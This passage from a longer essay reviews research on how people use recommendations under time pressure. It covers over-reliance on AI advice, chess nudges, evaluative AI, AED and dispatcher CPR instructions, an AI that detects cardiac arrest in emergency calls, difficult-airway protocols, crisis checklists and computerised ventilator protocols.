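The AI in this experiment estimated the percentage of tumour cells but did not tell anyone what to do with the sample. This means people can over-rely on an AI's descriptions as well as its instructions. An expert can in principle check the percentage by counting cells, but 10 seconds is not enough time to do it.

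Swaroop and colleagues used a softer kind of time pressure in their experiments with medicines for sick aliens. A 60-second timer for each puzzle turned red at zero, but participants could carry on until the session's fixed end. In the second experiment, people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start gave the same answer in 41% of the cases where it was wrong or second-best. With timers, this rose to 59%. Among people who had to answer before seeing the recommendation, the increase was smaller, from 36% to 44%.

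But the recommendation also helped people more when they were in a hurry. Immediate recommendations raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.77 without timers and from 0.51 to 0.74 with them, an improvement about twice as large. People did so badly on their own under time pressure that even an advisor with an accuracy of 0.70 helped a lot. Their poor unaided accuracy also means that the 59% includes people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, so not all of it is over-reliance.

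An earlier experiment by the same team found no reliable increase in over-reliance under time pressure. Its participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and they seem to have carried fast habits from the timed blocks into the untimed ones. In both experiments, each recommendation came with a short reason that was easy to check, so a recommendation without one might lead to more errors.

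Swaroop and colleagues also found that some people consistently relied on the AI more than others. The half of participants who followed flawed advice less often did better than both the AI alone and people without it. Under time pressure, the other half did better than unaided people but no better than the AI. On hard puzzles, this second group scored 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an advisor that knows a person's habits could sometimes do better by asking for the person's own answer before giving a recommendation, if there is time.

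### Good advice that leads to a bad next step

Even a correct recommendation can cause problems. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied about 300 chess players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to elite professionals. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the players completed full games with one of two kinds of help or with none. At some critical moments, an "action signal" showed the best move, while an "attention signal" indicated only that the moment was important.

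Both signals led to better results than no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. One player said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Attention signals prompted players to think harder and also improved their later moves. They gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit that action signals did. Novices gained less from them, probably because knowing that a move matters doesn't help much if they can't find a good one.

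The researchers report no time limit for individual moves. They say action signals may work better when speed is critical, such as in collision alarms, but their experiment did not test this.

A chess engine normally picks the move that is best if perfect play follows. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) shows that an advisor who can step in only once should instead choose the move with the highest Q(s, a), which is the expected result if the person takes action a in situation s and then continues in their own way. Suppose one move wins 90% of the time with perfect play afterwards, but only 50% of the time when the player continues alone. Another wins 75% of the time with perfect play and 65% with the player alone. The advisor should recommend the second move because the player is more likely to win after it.

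The friend in the restaurant is in a similar position after using the injector, which is another reason to give her an ordered plan. The advisor should also prefer a first action that she can follow up without expert help.

### The case for leaving the choice to the person

If wrong recommendations do so much damage, perhaps advisors should stop making recommendations. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says which decision is right, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what the person is proposing and gives evidence for and against it and any alternatives, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people at a talk to choose between them, only three preferred Bluster.

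Miller objects that a recommendation takes control away from the person. Someone who disagrees can reject it, but gets no help in assessing any other option. A recommendation also fits badly with how people reach judgements, which is by forming a hypothesis, looking for evidence and revising it. Explaining the recommendation doesn't solve this, because people often ignore explanations, and an explanation that defends one answer gives them little information about what could be wrong with it.

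Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", takes Prudence's approach. In one example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three. A doctor considering basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The tool provides both an option list and status information, and the doctor makes the decision.

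*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which people who received evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than people who received recommendations. However, they were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right. Adam and colleagues' descriptive flags had a similar drawback.

The vote for Prudence is weaker evidence, since people may not want to do the extra work when they have a real decision to make. Miller cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think before they saw the AI's answer slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked those designs least.

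Miller proposes evaluative AI only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a human is accountable and has time to explore the options. The restaurant emergency has high stakes but does not allow that time. Miller also doubts that evaluative AI would reduce the mental effort of deciding.

One study that Miller cites gives some support to committing early. Rudolph (2003) observed trainee anaesthetists and found that those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about all the options did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. Miller takes this as a reason to show people the evidence against an option as well as for it. But an ordered plan with a built-in sign of failure has the same structure as the best trainees' approach.

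### Who owns a decision made in seconds?

Single recommendations also face the moral objection that someone who only follows advice has not really made the decision. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) develops a version of this objection by separating three questions about responsibility. Accountability is about who deserves blame or praise, and answerability is about who can justify the decision. Attributability, which Zeiser connects with ownership, is about whose values the decision expresses.

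In Zeiser's example, a recruiter uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. She values diversity and team spirit, but doesn't know how the tool weighs them against experience. If she follows its recommendation, she may be accountable for the result, but the choice is less her own than if she had understood and endorsed the tool's priorities. Explaining those priorities to her, or letting her adjust them, would make the choice more her own.

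Giving her only descriptions would help too, but it would not remove the problem, because descriptions also depend on value judgements, such as which data to collect and what standard of fairness to apply. In Adam and colleagues' experiment, for example, someone has to decide how much risk of violence deserves a flag. Zeiser therefore suggests that ownership may come in degrees.

But leaving a decision to someone who has no time to evaluate the options does not make it more fully theirs. Suppose the friend in the restaurant picks the antihistamine from a list because she recognises the name from her experience of hay fever. That choice does not reflect her values. She wants the other woman to live, and an instruction to use the injector serves that aim. By Zeiser's own test of endorsement, following the instruction may be more her decision than guessing from the list. The list would leave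 her accountable for a choice she could not assess, which mainly protects the advisor.

People can also accept a recommendation before they need it. A pilot who has learned how TCAS works, and why its orders take priority over the controller's, has had time to accept the policy. When the pilot obeys an order within five seconds, they are carrying out a decision they made on the ground. Someone with a severe allergy can agree on an emergency plan with a doctor and explain it to friends.

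This reply is weaker when the person is an expert, because an expert may be able to contribute something even in a few seconds. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had only 10 seconds per image and still gave their own earlier estimates slightly more weight than the AI's. The reply also fails when people disagree about the aim. Zeiser notes that recovery is usually an uncontroversial goal in medicine but can be contested at the end of life. An instruction to start resuscitation assumes that the patient would want it, which is false if the patient has refused it, however urgent the situation. An advisor that might face such a case needs to find out the patient's wishes beforehand, or ask about them if there is time for one question.

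## Cardiac arrest: instructions for bystanders

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood and the person collapses, stops breathing normally and can die within minutes. *CPR with Chest Compression Alone or with Rescue Breathing* (Rea, Fahrenbruch and colleagues, 2010) reports that the first ambulance crew took an average of 6.5 minutes to arrive. Until then, a bystander can keep some blood moving by pushing hard on the chest, the core of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and can use a public defibrillator if there is one. Few bystanders have done either before, so defibrillators and emergency dispatchers give them one instruction at a time.

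### From heart rhythm to spoken instruction

An automated external defibrillator (AED) gives an electric shock to treat two heart rhythms: ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers without pumping, and rapid ventricular tachycardia, in which the heart beats too fast to pump properly. A shock can stop either rhythm and give a normal heartbeat the chance to return, but it does not help a heart with no electrical activity.

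The bystander doesn't need to know any of this. Once the device is on, a recorded voice tells them to bare the person's chest and attach two sticky pads, which pick up the heart's electrical signal. The voice then tells everyone to stand clear. Over several seconds, the software classifies the rhythm using features of the signal such as the height, speed and regularity of the waves. If the rhythm is shockable, the device charges and tells the bystander to press a button. If not, it tells them to do CPR. After about two minutes of CPR, it checks the rhythm again.

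On the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, the instruction to do CPR is at level 4, a single suggestion. The shock is closer to level 5, because the machine prepares it and the person only approves it. The bystander can refuse a shock, but pressing the button does nothing unless the device has found a shockable rhythm, so someone who panics cannot make the most dangerous mistake of shocking a person who doesn't need it.

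Blood stops flowing when bystanders stop compressions to stand clear, but compressions distort the heart signal that the defibrillator analyzes. In tests reported in *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, one manufacturer's software detected every case of ventricular fibrillation in clean recordings, but only 72% when compressions had corrupted them. Some newer devices start their analysis during compressions and need a shorter pause. According to *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, one of these detected 94.9% of shockable rhythms in real arrests and correctly advised against a shock for at least 99.3% of non-shockable rhythms.

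### Why the accuracy requirements are unequal

An AED's sensitivity is the share of shockable rhythms for which it advises a shock, and its specificity is the share of other rhythms for which it doesn't. *Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms* gives the American Heart Association's minimums for both, which depend on how harmful each error can be.

| Heart rhythm | Requirement | Main cost of an error |
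|---|---|---|
| Shockable | Sensitivity above 90% | The shock has to wait for a later check |
| Normal | Specificity above 99% | The shock may stop a heart that is beating well |
| Other non-shockable | Specificity above 95% | The shock usually does no good and interrupts CPR |

Missing a rhythm that needs a shock is a serious error for a defibrillator, because each minute without a shock lowers the chance of survival. But the bystander continues CPR in the meantime, and the next check may detect the rhythm. A shock to a healthy heart can cause cardiac arrest.

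Specificity also matters because most patients do not have a shockable rhythm. In the trial by Rea and colleagues, about 32% did. At that rate, a device with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would miss 32 shockable rhythms and wrongly advise 34 shocks among 1,000 patients. With 90% specificity, it would wrongly advise 68.

Errors in real use follow the same pattern. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children, found that the software missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms but misread 3 of 1,515 non-shockable rhythms as shockable. The missed rhythms came from seven children, and five of the six with known outcomes still regained a pulse before reaching hospital.

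A repeat check can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose AED at first correctly found no shockable rhythm. His slow heartbeats then paused while the analysis was still running. The device misclassified the remaining small waves as ventricular fibrillation and delivered a shock. It counted waves as small as 0.08 millivolts, a lower limit than some other AEDs use. A low limit helps a device detect weak fibrillation but makes this mistake more likely.

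### Schoolchildren and volunteers

In *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator*, Gundry and colleagues (1999) tested how far the prompts can replace training. Fifteen untrained children and 22 ambulance professionals each used an AED in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, and the professionals took 67. Every child placed the pads acceptably and stayed clear during the shock. A mock arrest is much less frightening than a real one, but the children knew so little that the device must have supplied most of what they needed.

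*Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004) reports the results of the Public Access Defibrillation trial, which tested AEDs in real emergencies. The trial randomly assigned 993 places, such as shopping centres and apartment complexes, to have volunteers trained in CPR alone or in both CPR and AED use. In the places with AEDs, 30 of 128 people with cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 in the others. The volunteers gave no inappropriate shocks. The trial shows that the combination of device, prompts and training saves lives, but it doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of having a defibrillator at all.

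### Two questions over the phone

Most cardiac arrests happen at home, where AEDs are rare, so the first instructions usually come from an emergency dispatcher. According to ABC News' *Experts Say CPR by Untrained Bystander a Good Idea*, dispatchers in King County, Washington, ask whether the person is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If both answers are no, the dispatcher tells the caller to get the person onto a hard surface and start CPR. The word "normally" matters because some people gasp for a while after their heart stops, and a caller may report this as breathing.

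The two questions produce many false alarms. *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (White, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,700 King County calls in which dispatchers began CPR instructions. In 45% of them, the person was not in cardiac arrest. Fewer than half of these people received compressions, and the researchers followed up 247 of those who did. Twenty-nine had discomfort and six had injuries that the CPR had probably or possibly caused. Five had a fracture, but none had damage to an internal organ.

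A rough calculation shows why dispatchers should accept so many false alarms. Bray, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *Adult Basic Life Support*, write that bystander CPR more than doubles survival, so suppose it raises survival from 6% to 12%. Suppose also that compressions injure 2.4% of people who are not in arrest, as in King County, and that one injury is a twentieth as bad as a death. If p is the probability of cardiac arrest, starting CPR is better when:

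0.06p > 0.024 × 0.05 × (1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 2%. Even if an injury were half as bad as a death, the threshold would be only 17%, and in King County 55% of the people were in arrest. Dispatchers don't have to work this out during a call, because the people who wrote the two questions have already decided which error is worse.

Dispatchers can also stop CPR that was started by mistake. In the trial by Rea and colleagues, they stayed on the line while the caller did 50 compressions, counting aloud, and could then ask about signs of life. This check cannot catch every mistake. Dispatchers tried to exclude people who had refused resuscitation in advance, but 53 of the 2,104 patients who went on to receive advanced care turned out to have a do-not-resuscitate order.

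### Leaving out the breaths

Traditional CPR alternates compressions with rescue breaths, which are harder to explain over the phone. In three randomised trials, dispatchers gave bystanders instructions either for both or for compressions alone.

| Trial | Survival, compressions only | Survival, compressions and breaths | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2000 | 14.6% | 10.4% | 0.18 |
| Washington State and London, 2010 | 12.5% | 11.0% | 0.31 |
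| Sweden, 2010 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.29 |

The Swedish figures are for survival after 30 days, and the others are for survival until the patient left hospital. Survival was higher with the simpler instructions in all three trials, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Hallstrom, Cobb and colleagues (2000) report the Seattle trial in *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation by chest compression alone or with mouth-to-mouth ventilation*. Instructions for compressions alone took 1.4 minutes less to give than instructions that included mouth-to-mouth, and dispatchers completed them in 81% of cases, compared with 62%. In the second trial, with 1,941 patients, Rea and colleagues found from recordings that 80.5% of callers given the simpler instructions did compressions, compared with 72.7% of callers also told to give breaths. Forty-nine callers in the latter group gave breaths but never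 started compressions.

The simpler instructions may have benefits beyond getting more people to start CPR. When Rea and colleagues looked only at patients who received compressions, the differences in favour of the simpler instructions were generally larger. Pausing for breaths interrupts blood flow, and an untrained person's breaths may do little good.

The Swedish trial by Svensson and colleagues, summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *Compression-Only CPR or Standard CPR in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2010), was too small to settle which kind of CPR is better. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form* (2018), the researchers first planned for 2,213 patients in each group to detect a difference of two percentage points. They later cut the target to 1,000, and ended up with 1,276 patients in total.

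Hüpfl, Selig and Nagele (2010) pooled the three trials and found that 14% of patients survived with compressions alone and 12% with compressions and breaths, a ratio of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). This would mean one more survivor for every 41 patients, but the confidence interval for that number runs from 20 to 1,250.

Even this result depends on which measure of survival is used. The totals show that Hüpfl and colleagues used survival to hospital discharge for the Swedish trial, and had that figure for fewer than 600 of its 1,276 patients. Using 30-day survival for all the Swedish patients instead gives pooled rates of about 11.5% and 9.5%. The ratio is almost the same, at 1.20, but the lower end of its interval is almost exactly 1. The trials therefore make it likely that simpler instructions are at least as good, but don't prove that they are better.

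Simplicity seems to matter less for professionals. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about cardiac arrest management?* describes a trial in which professionals gave 23,711 patients either continuous compressions or compressions with pauses for breaths. Survival was 9.0% with continuous compressions and 9.7% with pauses, not a statistically significant difference.

### Would it help to ask about the cause?

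Compressions alone may be the wrong advice for some patients. Rea and colleagues found that when the arrest began with a heart problem, 15.5% of patients survived with compressions alone and 12.3% with compressions plus breaths. For other causes, such as breathing problems and overdoses, the figures were 5.0% and 7.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern makes sense because people who stopped breathing first are already short of oxygen.

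Rea and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers always matched the instructions to the cause, 156 out of 1,000 patients would survive with good brain function, compared with 144 if everyone received compressions alone and 115 if everyone received breaths too.

But dispatchers would first have to identify the cause. Based on the trial's figures, adding breaths lowers a heart patient's chance of surviving with good brain function by about 5.5 percentage points and raises another patient's chance by only about 2.5. About 70% of the patients had heart problems, so if dispatchers were equally accurate for both groups, they would have to be right about 83% of the time for tailored instructions to improve outcomes overall. This assumes that asking takes no time. A cause that is obvious from the caller's first words, such as drowning, is a better reason to change the instructions than one that takes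 several questions to find.

### Wording and current guidelines

Small changes in wording can affect what callers do. *Instructions to "push as hard as you can" improve average chest compression depth* (Mirza, Brown and colleagues, 2008) combined two randomised simulations with 332 participants. Those told to "push as hard as you can" reached an average depth of 36 millimetres, compared with 30 for those told to push down firmly two inches. The vaguer instruction probably worked better because people can't judge two inches on somebody's chest. Most compressions in both groups were still too shallow.

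Seeing the caller may help dispatchers correct such errors. *Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* pooled manikin simulations in which participants averaged 108 compressions a minute with video instructions and 91 with audio alone. Guidelines recommend 100 to 120. Faster compressions on a manikin do not necessarily mean more survivors. Bray and colleagues judged the overall evidence too weak to endorse any particular way of improving dispatchers' instructions.

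The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which reviews the evidence behind national guidelines, strongly recommends that dispatchers tell callers to give compressions alone to adults with suspected cardiac arrest (Bray et al.). The committee rates the evidence as low-certainty and considered the trials too different from each other, and too prone to bias, to pool. But it gave more weight to getting bystanders to start compressions at all. It suggests that bystanders trained in CPR also give breaths if they are able and willing.

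The committee also advises dispatchers to ask about an AED only after CPR has started, and to send someone to look for one only if there is more than one rescuer. Once the AED arrives, the dispatcher should offer help with using it. These instructions are close to an ordered plan, but the caller hears each step only when it is due.

Children need different instructions because their arrests more often start with breathing problems. Bowman reports in *Dispatchers Now Have Different CPR Instructions for Adults and Children* that, under the American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines, dispatchers should include breaths in CPR instructions for children but not for adults. Age is a useful way to choose between the two because the caller can usually give it in a second.

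For trained bystanders, the best instruction is still uncertain. TCTMD's *Hands-Only CPR for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Gaining Traction, With Good Results* reports Swedish data in which the odds of survival were 2.6 times as high with standard CPR as with none, and 2.0 times as high with compressions alone. People who gave breaths may have been more skilled, which would explain some of the gap. Sweden's Karolinska Institutet is leading a randomised trial that compares the two methods among trained bystanders. In May 2026 the trial was still recruiting towards a target of 3,260 patients, according to the institute's *Compression Only CPR Versus Standard CPR in Out-Of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

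### An AI that listens for cardiac arrest

These instructions help only if the dispatcher recognises the arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. In about 169,000 calls, it detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

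When the estimate passed a set threshold, the researchers randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The alert gave status information, but its protocol called for dispatchers who accepted it to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alert.

The alerts made little difference. Among calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, they took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise the arrest. The AI reached its threshold about 20 seconds earlier, but from that point, dispatchers who saw the alert responded only two seconds sooner than those who didn't.

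One reason is that dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial included only arrests that the AI had detected, and these were apparently easier for dispatchers to recognize too. Even if they had accepted every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10. The result is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a gain of almost seven points, so it does not rule out a useful benefit.

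False alarms probably mattered too. About 82% of the alerts shown to dispatchers were for people who were not in cardiac arrest, so waiting for more information was often reasonable. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that accepting every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests, but would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Dispatchers in the trial had to make this trade-off one alert at a time. An emergency service could instead decide in advance whether the extra ambulances are acceptable and, if so, require dispatchers to act on every alert.

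Better recognition would not close the larger gap between recognising an arrest and giving CPR instructions. Dispatchers in the alert group recognised 296 arrests, but 90 of these did not lead to instructions. In some calls there may have been a good reason, such as a caller who could not reach the patient. In others, a prompt with the first words of the CPR instructions might have helped more than an alert about the diagnosis. There is little evidence on such designs. A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, found only three studies of AI for recognising arrests or activating the emergency response.

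## Emergency protocols for clinical teams

Unlike bystanders, who need instructions because they know too little to choose a treatment, hospital teams know several treatments but often make the mistake of persisting with one that isn't working. Protocol designers try to prevent this by deciding in advance what the team should try first, how often to try it, and what sign means they should move on.

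### Four plans for a blocked route to the lungs

Drugs used in general anaesthesia often stop a patient's breathing. The anaesthetist then usually intubates the patient, passing a tube through the mouth into the windpipe. If this fails and nothing else gets oxygen into the lungs, the patient can suffer brain damage or die within minutes.

*Beyond Mallampati* (2026), a review of tests for predicting difficult intubation, cites records of 188,064 Danish patients in which anaesthetists had not anticipated 93% of the difficult intubations. When they did expect difficulty, they were right only a quarter of the time. If teams prepared a rescue plan only for patients who seemed likely to need it, most of those who did need it would not have one.

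The UK's Difficult Airway Society therefore asks teams to prepare for failure with every patient. Its current guideline, *Difficult Airway Society 2025 guidelines for management of unanticipated difficult tracheal intubation* (2025), keeps a fixed sequence of four plans. The limits and signs in the table come from the society's *DAS 2025 AirDrills* (2026), a script that teams use to rehearse the sequence.

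| Plan | What the team does | When to move on | What the team announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes a tube into the windpipe, using a video camera to see the way | Three attempts have failed, plus one extra | "Failed intubation" |
| B | Inserts a supraglottic airway, a device that sits above the voice box | Three attempts have failed, plus one extra | "Failed SAD ventilation" |
| C | Pushes oxygen in through a tightly held facemask | Oxygen still isn't reaching the lungs | "Cannot intubate, cannot oxygenate" |
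| D | Cuts into the windpipe through the front of the neck | | |

The extra attempt is meant for a more experienced colleague. The team judges whether an attempt has worked by using a monitor that measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. A sustained trace means gas is moving in and out of the lungs, so the team doesn't have to rely on the anaesthetist's impression that the tube went in.

A list of the same four techniques would leave the team to work out the order, and when to stop trying each one, while the patient's oxygen was falling. The fixed order also lets people prepare the next step early, because they know which equipment it needs. In the drill, an assistant opens the surgical kit as soon as Plan B has failed, while the anaesthetist is still trying the facemask.

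### Why the number of attempts has a limit

The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) reports considerable evidence that repeated attempts to secure a patient's airway make later attempts less likely to succeed and lead to worse outcomes. This is partly because each attempt can cause swelling or bleeding. But a failed attempt is also evidence that the patient's airway was difficult to begin with.

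Failed attempts can be strong evidence that a patient is difficult to intubate. In an invented example, 95% of patients are easy to intubate, with a 95% chance of success on each attempt, and the other 5% are difficult, with a 20% chance. The first attempt on a random patient succeeds 91% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the next attempt will succeed is 61%. It drops to 25% after two failures and 20% after three, even if the attempts do no damage. An anaesthetist who remembers hundreds of easy intubations may still feel that the next attempt will probably work.

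Suppose that a supraglottic airway would work in 85% of these patients, and that either technique takes a minute. If the team is willing to try both, the chance that at least one works is 88% in either order. But the patient waits an average of 1.15 minutes if the team tries the device first, and 1.8 minutes if it attempts intubation again first. Intubation is still a sensible Plan A because it usually works the first time, and a tube in the windpipe protects the lungs better from stomach contents. After several failed attempts, the device becomes the better next step, and a limit on attempts agreed in advance makes the team switch to it.

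The commander at the plastics factory fire also knew a sign that his first action was failing, but he had learned it from experience. Few anaesthetists see enough failed intubations to learn such signs that way.

### Settling the details of the last resort

Plan D is the step teams are most likely to delay. The Difficult Airway Society's *Plan D eFONA Action card Vertical Skin Incision* (2025) leaves them little to decide when they reach it. The operator makes a vertical cut 8 to 10 centimetres long, separates the tissue with their fingers and feels for the cricothyroid membrane, a soft gap in the cartilage at the front of the throat. They then cut through the membrane, slide a thin guide along the blade into the windpipe and pass a size 6 tube over it. They work by feel because blood will probably block their view.

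The vertical cut is the default unless someone has already confirmed that the membrane can be felt through the skin, in which case a smaller, horizontal cut is possible. The team therefore doesn't have to choose a technique during the crisis, when a wrong guess about the anatomy would do the most harm. Such guesses are often wrong in some groups of patients. *Beyond Mallampati* cites a study in which clinicians correctly located the membrane by touch in 71% of non-obese women in labour, but in only 39% of obese women in labour.

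Once delay is no longer dangerous, the plan changes from ordered steps to a list of options. If the supraglottic airway works, the team is supposed to stop, think and discuss four options: wake the patient, go ahead with essential surgery, intubate through the device, or make an opening in the neck. The default is to wake the patient. With oxygen flowing, a few minutes of discussion adds little risk, and the team may know things the guideline couldn't take into account, such as how urgent the operation is.

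### Why teams still get stuck

A written limit doesn't guarantee that people will stop. The Difficult Airway Society's *Human Factors in Airway Management* (2026) lists reasons teams go wrong. Anaesthetists fixate on intubation and lose track of the time and the number of attempts. Optimism delays the decision to cut into the neck. Assistants are unsure when to speak up, or feel unable to challenge a senior doctor. Teams also make the mistake of continuing with their original plan after restoring the patient's oxygen, instead of waking the patient.

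The society's remedies include training assistants to prompt the anaesthetist and setting standard triggers for preparing Plan D. The spoken announcements make prompting easier, because a junior assistant who objects to a sixth attempt at intubation can point to a limit the anaesthetist has already accepted instead of questioning a senior colleague's judgement.

The guideline took three years, 65 meetings and a review of 1,241 papers. Its recommendations rest on expert consensus as well as evidence, and that effort does not prove that patients do better when teams follow this sequence. Madden and Dua argue in *DAS 2025 Education Package* that guidelines improve safety only once they become routine. The society therefore supplies videos, tabletop drills and full simulations along with the charts. Clinicians downloaded these materials more than 31,000 times in the first two months, which shows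 interest but does not show that care improved.

### Do checklists help in a crisis?

Crisis checklists apply the same idea to other operating-room emergencies. They list the critical steps for an event such as a cardiac arrest, massive bleeding or a severe allergic reaction, so that a team doesn't have to recall them under stress. These crises are common across a large hospital but rare for any one clinician, which makes them hard to study and learn from. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga, Bader et al., 2013) tested the checklists with teams from one academic hospital and two community hospitals.

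According to HealthDay's *Checklists Up Performance in Operating-Room Crises*, 17 teams managed 106 simulated crises, half with checklists and half from memory. Each team worked both ways, and researchers randomly assigned which crises it handled with checklists. Teams missed 6% of critical steps with checklists and 23% without them, and every team did better with checklists.

The benefit of a checklist adds up over the many steps of an emergency. If a crisis had ten critical steps and misses were independent, a team would complete all ten about 54% of the time with a checklist and 7% without one. Real misses probably cluster in the hardest cases, which would narrow this gap.

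The trial measured whether teams followed recommended steps, not whether patients survived. The teams knew they were in a simulation and whether they had a checklist. In a real crisis, someone has to remember that the checklist exists, find it and choose the right page. A checklist for bleeding won't help a team that has mistaken an allergic reaction for bleeding.

Evidence from real emergencies is much thinner. Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues (2016) surveyed anaesthesia residents at Stanford 15 months after their hospital introduced an emergency manual. Nineteen residents, 45% of those who responded, had used it in a real critical event. Fifteen of the 19 agreed that it had helped the team give better care, and the others were neutral. This suggests that teams can use such aids under real pressure, but the survey was small, relied on people's own impressions and had no comparison group.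 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* reports that 97% of participants in Arriaga and colleagues' trial said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient, which is also an opinion, though an informed one.

### A ventilator protocol that gives one instruction

A printed checklist has the same steps for every patient with a given emergency. In the 1980s, Alan Morris and colleagues at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City built computerised protocols that gave instructions based on each patient's measurements. The patients had severe lung failure and were on ventilators, which doctors must keep adjusting for days or weeks.

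The protocols began as a way to make a clinical trial fair. The hospital was comparing a new treatment, which removed carbon dioxide from the blood outside the body, with ordinary ventilation. Staff might have given closer attention to patients on the more exciting treatment, so the researchers wanted oxygen treatment to follow the same rules in both groups.

*Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation* (Henderson, Crapo and colleagues, 1992) describes a computer system for managing patients' blood oxygen. A team of 14 doctors and nurses agreed on about 25 pages of flow diagrams, which programmers turned into about 12,000 lines of code. Whenever a new blood oxygen measurement arrived, the computer combined it with other data and displayed one instruction, such as to increase the oxygen in the patient's air supply from 50% to 60%.

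Staff could override an instruction if the protocol didn't cover the problem, if an unstable patient needed immediate treatment, or if they had a medical reason to challenge it. When a doctor challenged the protocol's logic, the whole team discussed and settled the objection. An objection about one patient could therefore improve the instructions for later patients.

Henderson and colleagues reviewed 21,347 instructions for 80 patients. They counted an instruction as correct if it matched the paper flow diagrams, so the figures measure how accurately the computer applied the agreed rules, not whether those rules were best for the patient.

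| Patients | Instructions | Correct | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 1,892 | 71.5% | 63.8% |
| Next 72 | 19,455 | 92.8% | 92.3% |

Compliance rose as the instructions became more accurate. In a subset of 12 patients, staff followed all but 59 of the 2,337 correct instructions (97.5%) but only 27.3% of the incorrect ones. As a result, about 11% of the instructions issued were incorrect, compared with about 3.5% of those carried out.

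This is much better than the pathologists managed under Rosbach and colleagues' 10-second countdown, and several features of the protocol help explain why. The staff used it around the clock and had learned to predict its instructions, so a strange one stood out. Most errors with an identified cause came from missing, late or unrepresentative data, which staff could check at the bedside. For example, clearing a patient's airway can briefly lower their blood oxygen, and an instruction based on that reading would be wrong a few minutes later. Staff often corrected the data and asked the computer for a new instruction.

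They still followed 82 incorrect instructions. Henderson and colleagues argue that this was not blind obedience, because each step was small and an instruction that differed from the diagrams could still be reasonable. No one reported a clinical error caused by the protocol. Small steps also make mistakes easier to reverse, since the next measurement will show whether the patient is getting worse. By contrast, a pilot who climbs when they should descend may have no time to recover.

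Staff were more likely to follow an instruction to wait than one to change the treatment. In the subset, they followed 97% of instructions to wait, 89% of instructions to increase treatment and 87% of instructions to reduce it. Waiting requires no work and continues what staff are already doing. Similarly, pilots were more likely to obey an order to climb if they were already climbing.

Patients in the hospital's trial survived about four times as often as earlier patients with the same condition (39% against 9%). Other aspects of care may also have changed, so this comparison cannot show that the protocols saved lives. The firmer finding is that experienced clinicians will accept single recommendations for a complex treatment if the recommendations are usually right and clinicians can refuse them.

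Recording why clinicians refuse a protocol's instructions can help designers tell whether a rule is bad or a user is reluctant. Clemmer, East and colleagues (1998) tested a related protocol, for taking patients off ventilators, on nine patients. Respiratory therapists accepted or declined each instruction, and the program tracked their reasons for not complying.

### Does naming the action change what doctors do?

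Many medical tools provide information without recommending an action. Reilly and Evans, in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006), distinguish prediction rules from decision rules. A prediction rule estimates how likely a diagnosis or outcome is. A decision rule also recommends what to do at each level of risk. For a sore throat, a prediction rule might give a 50% chance of a bacterial infection, while a decision rule would specify whether to test, prescribe or do neither.

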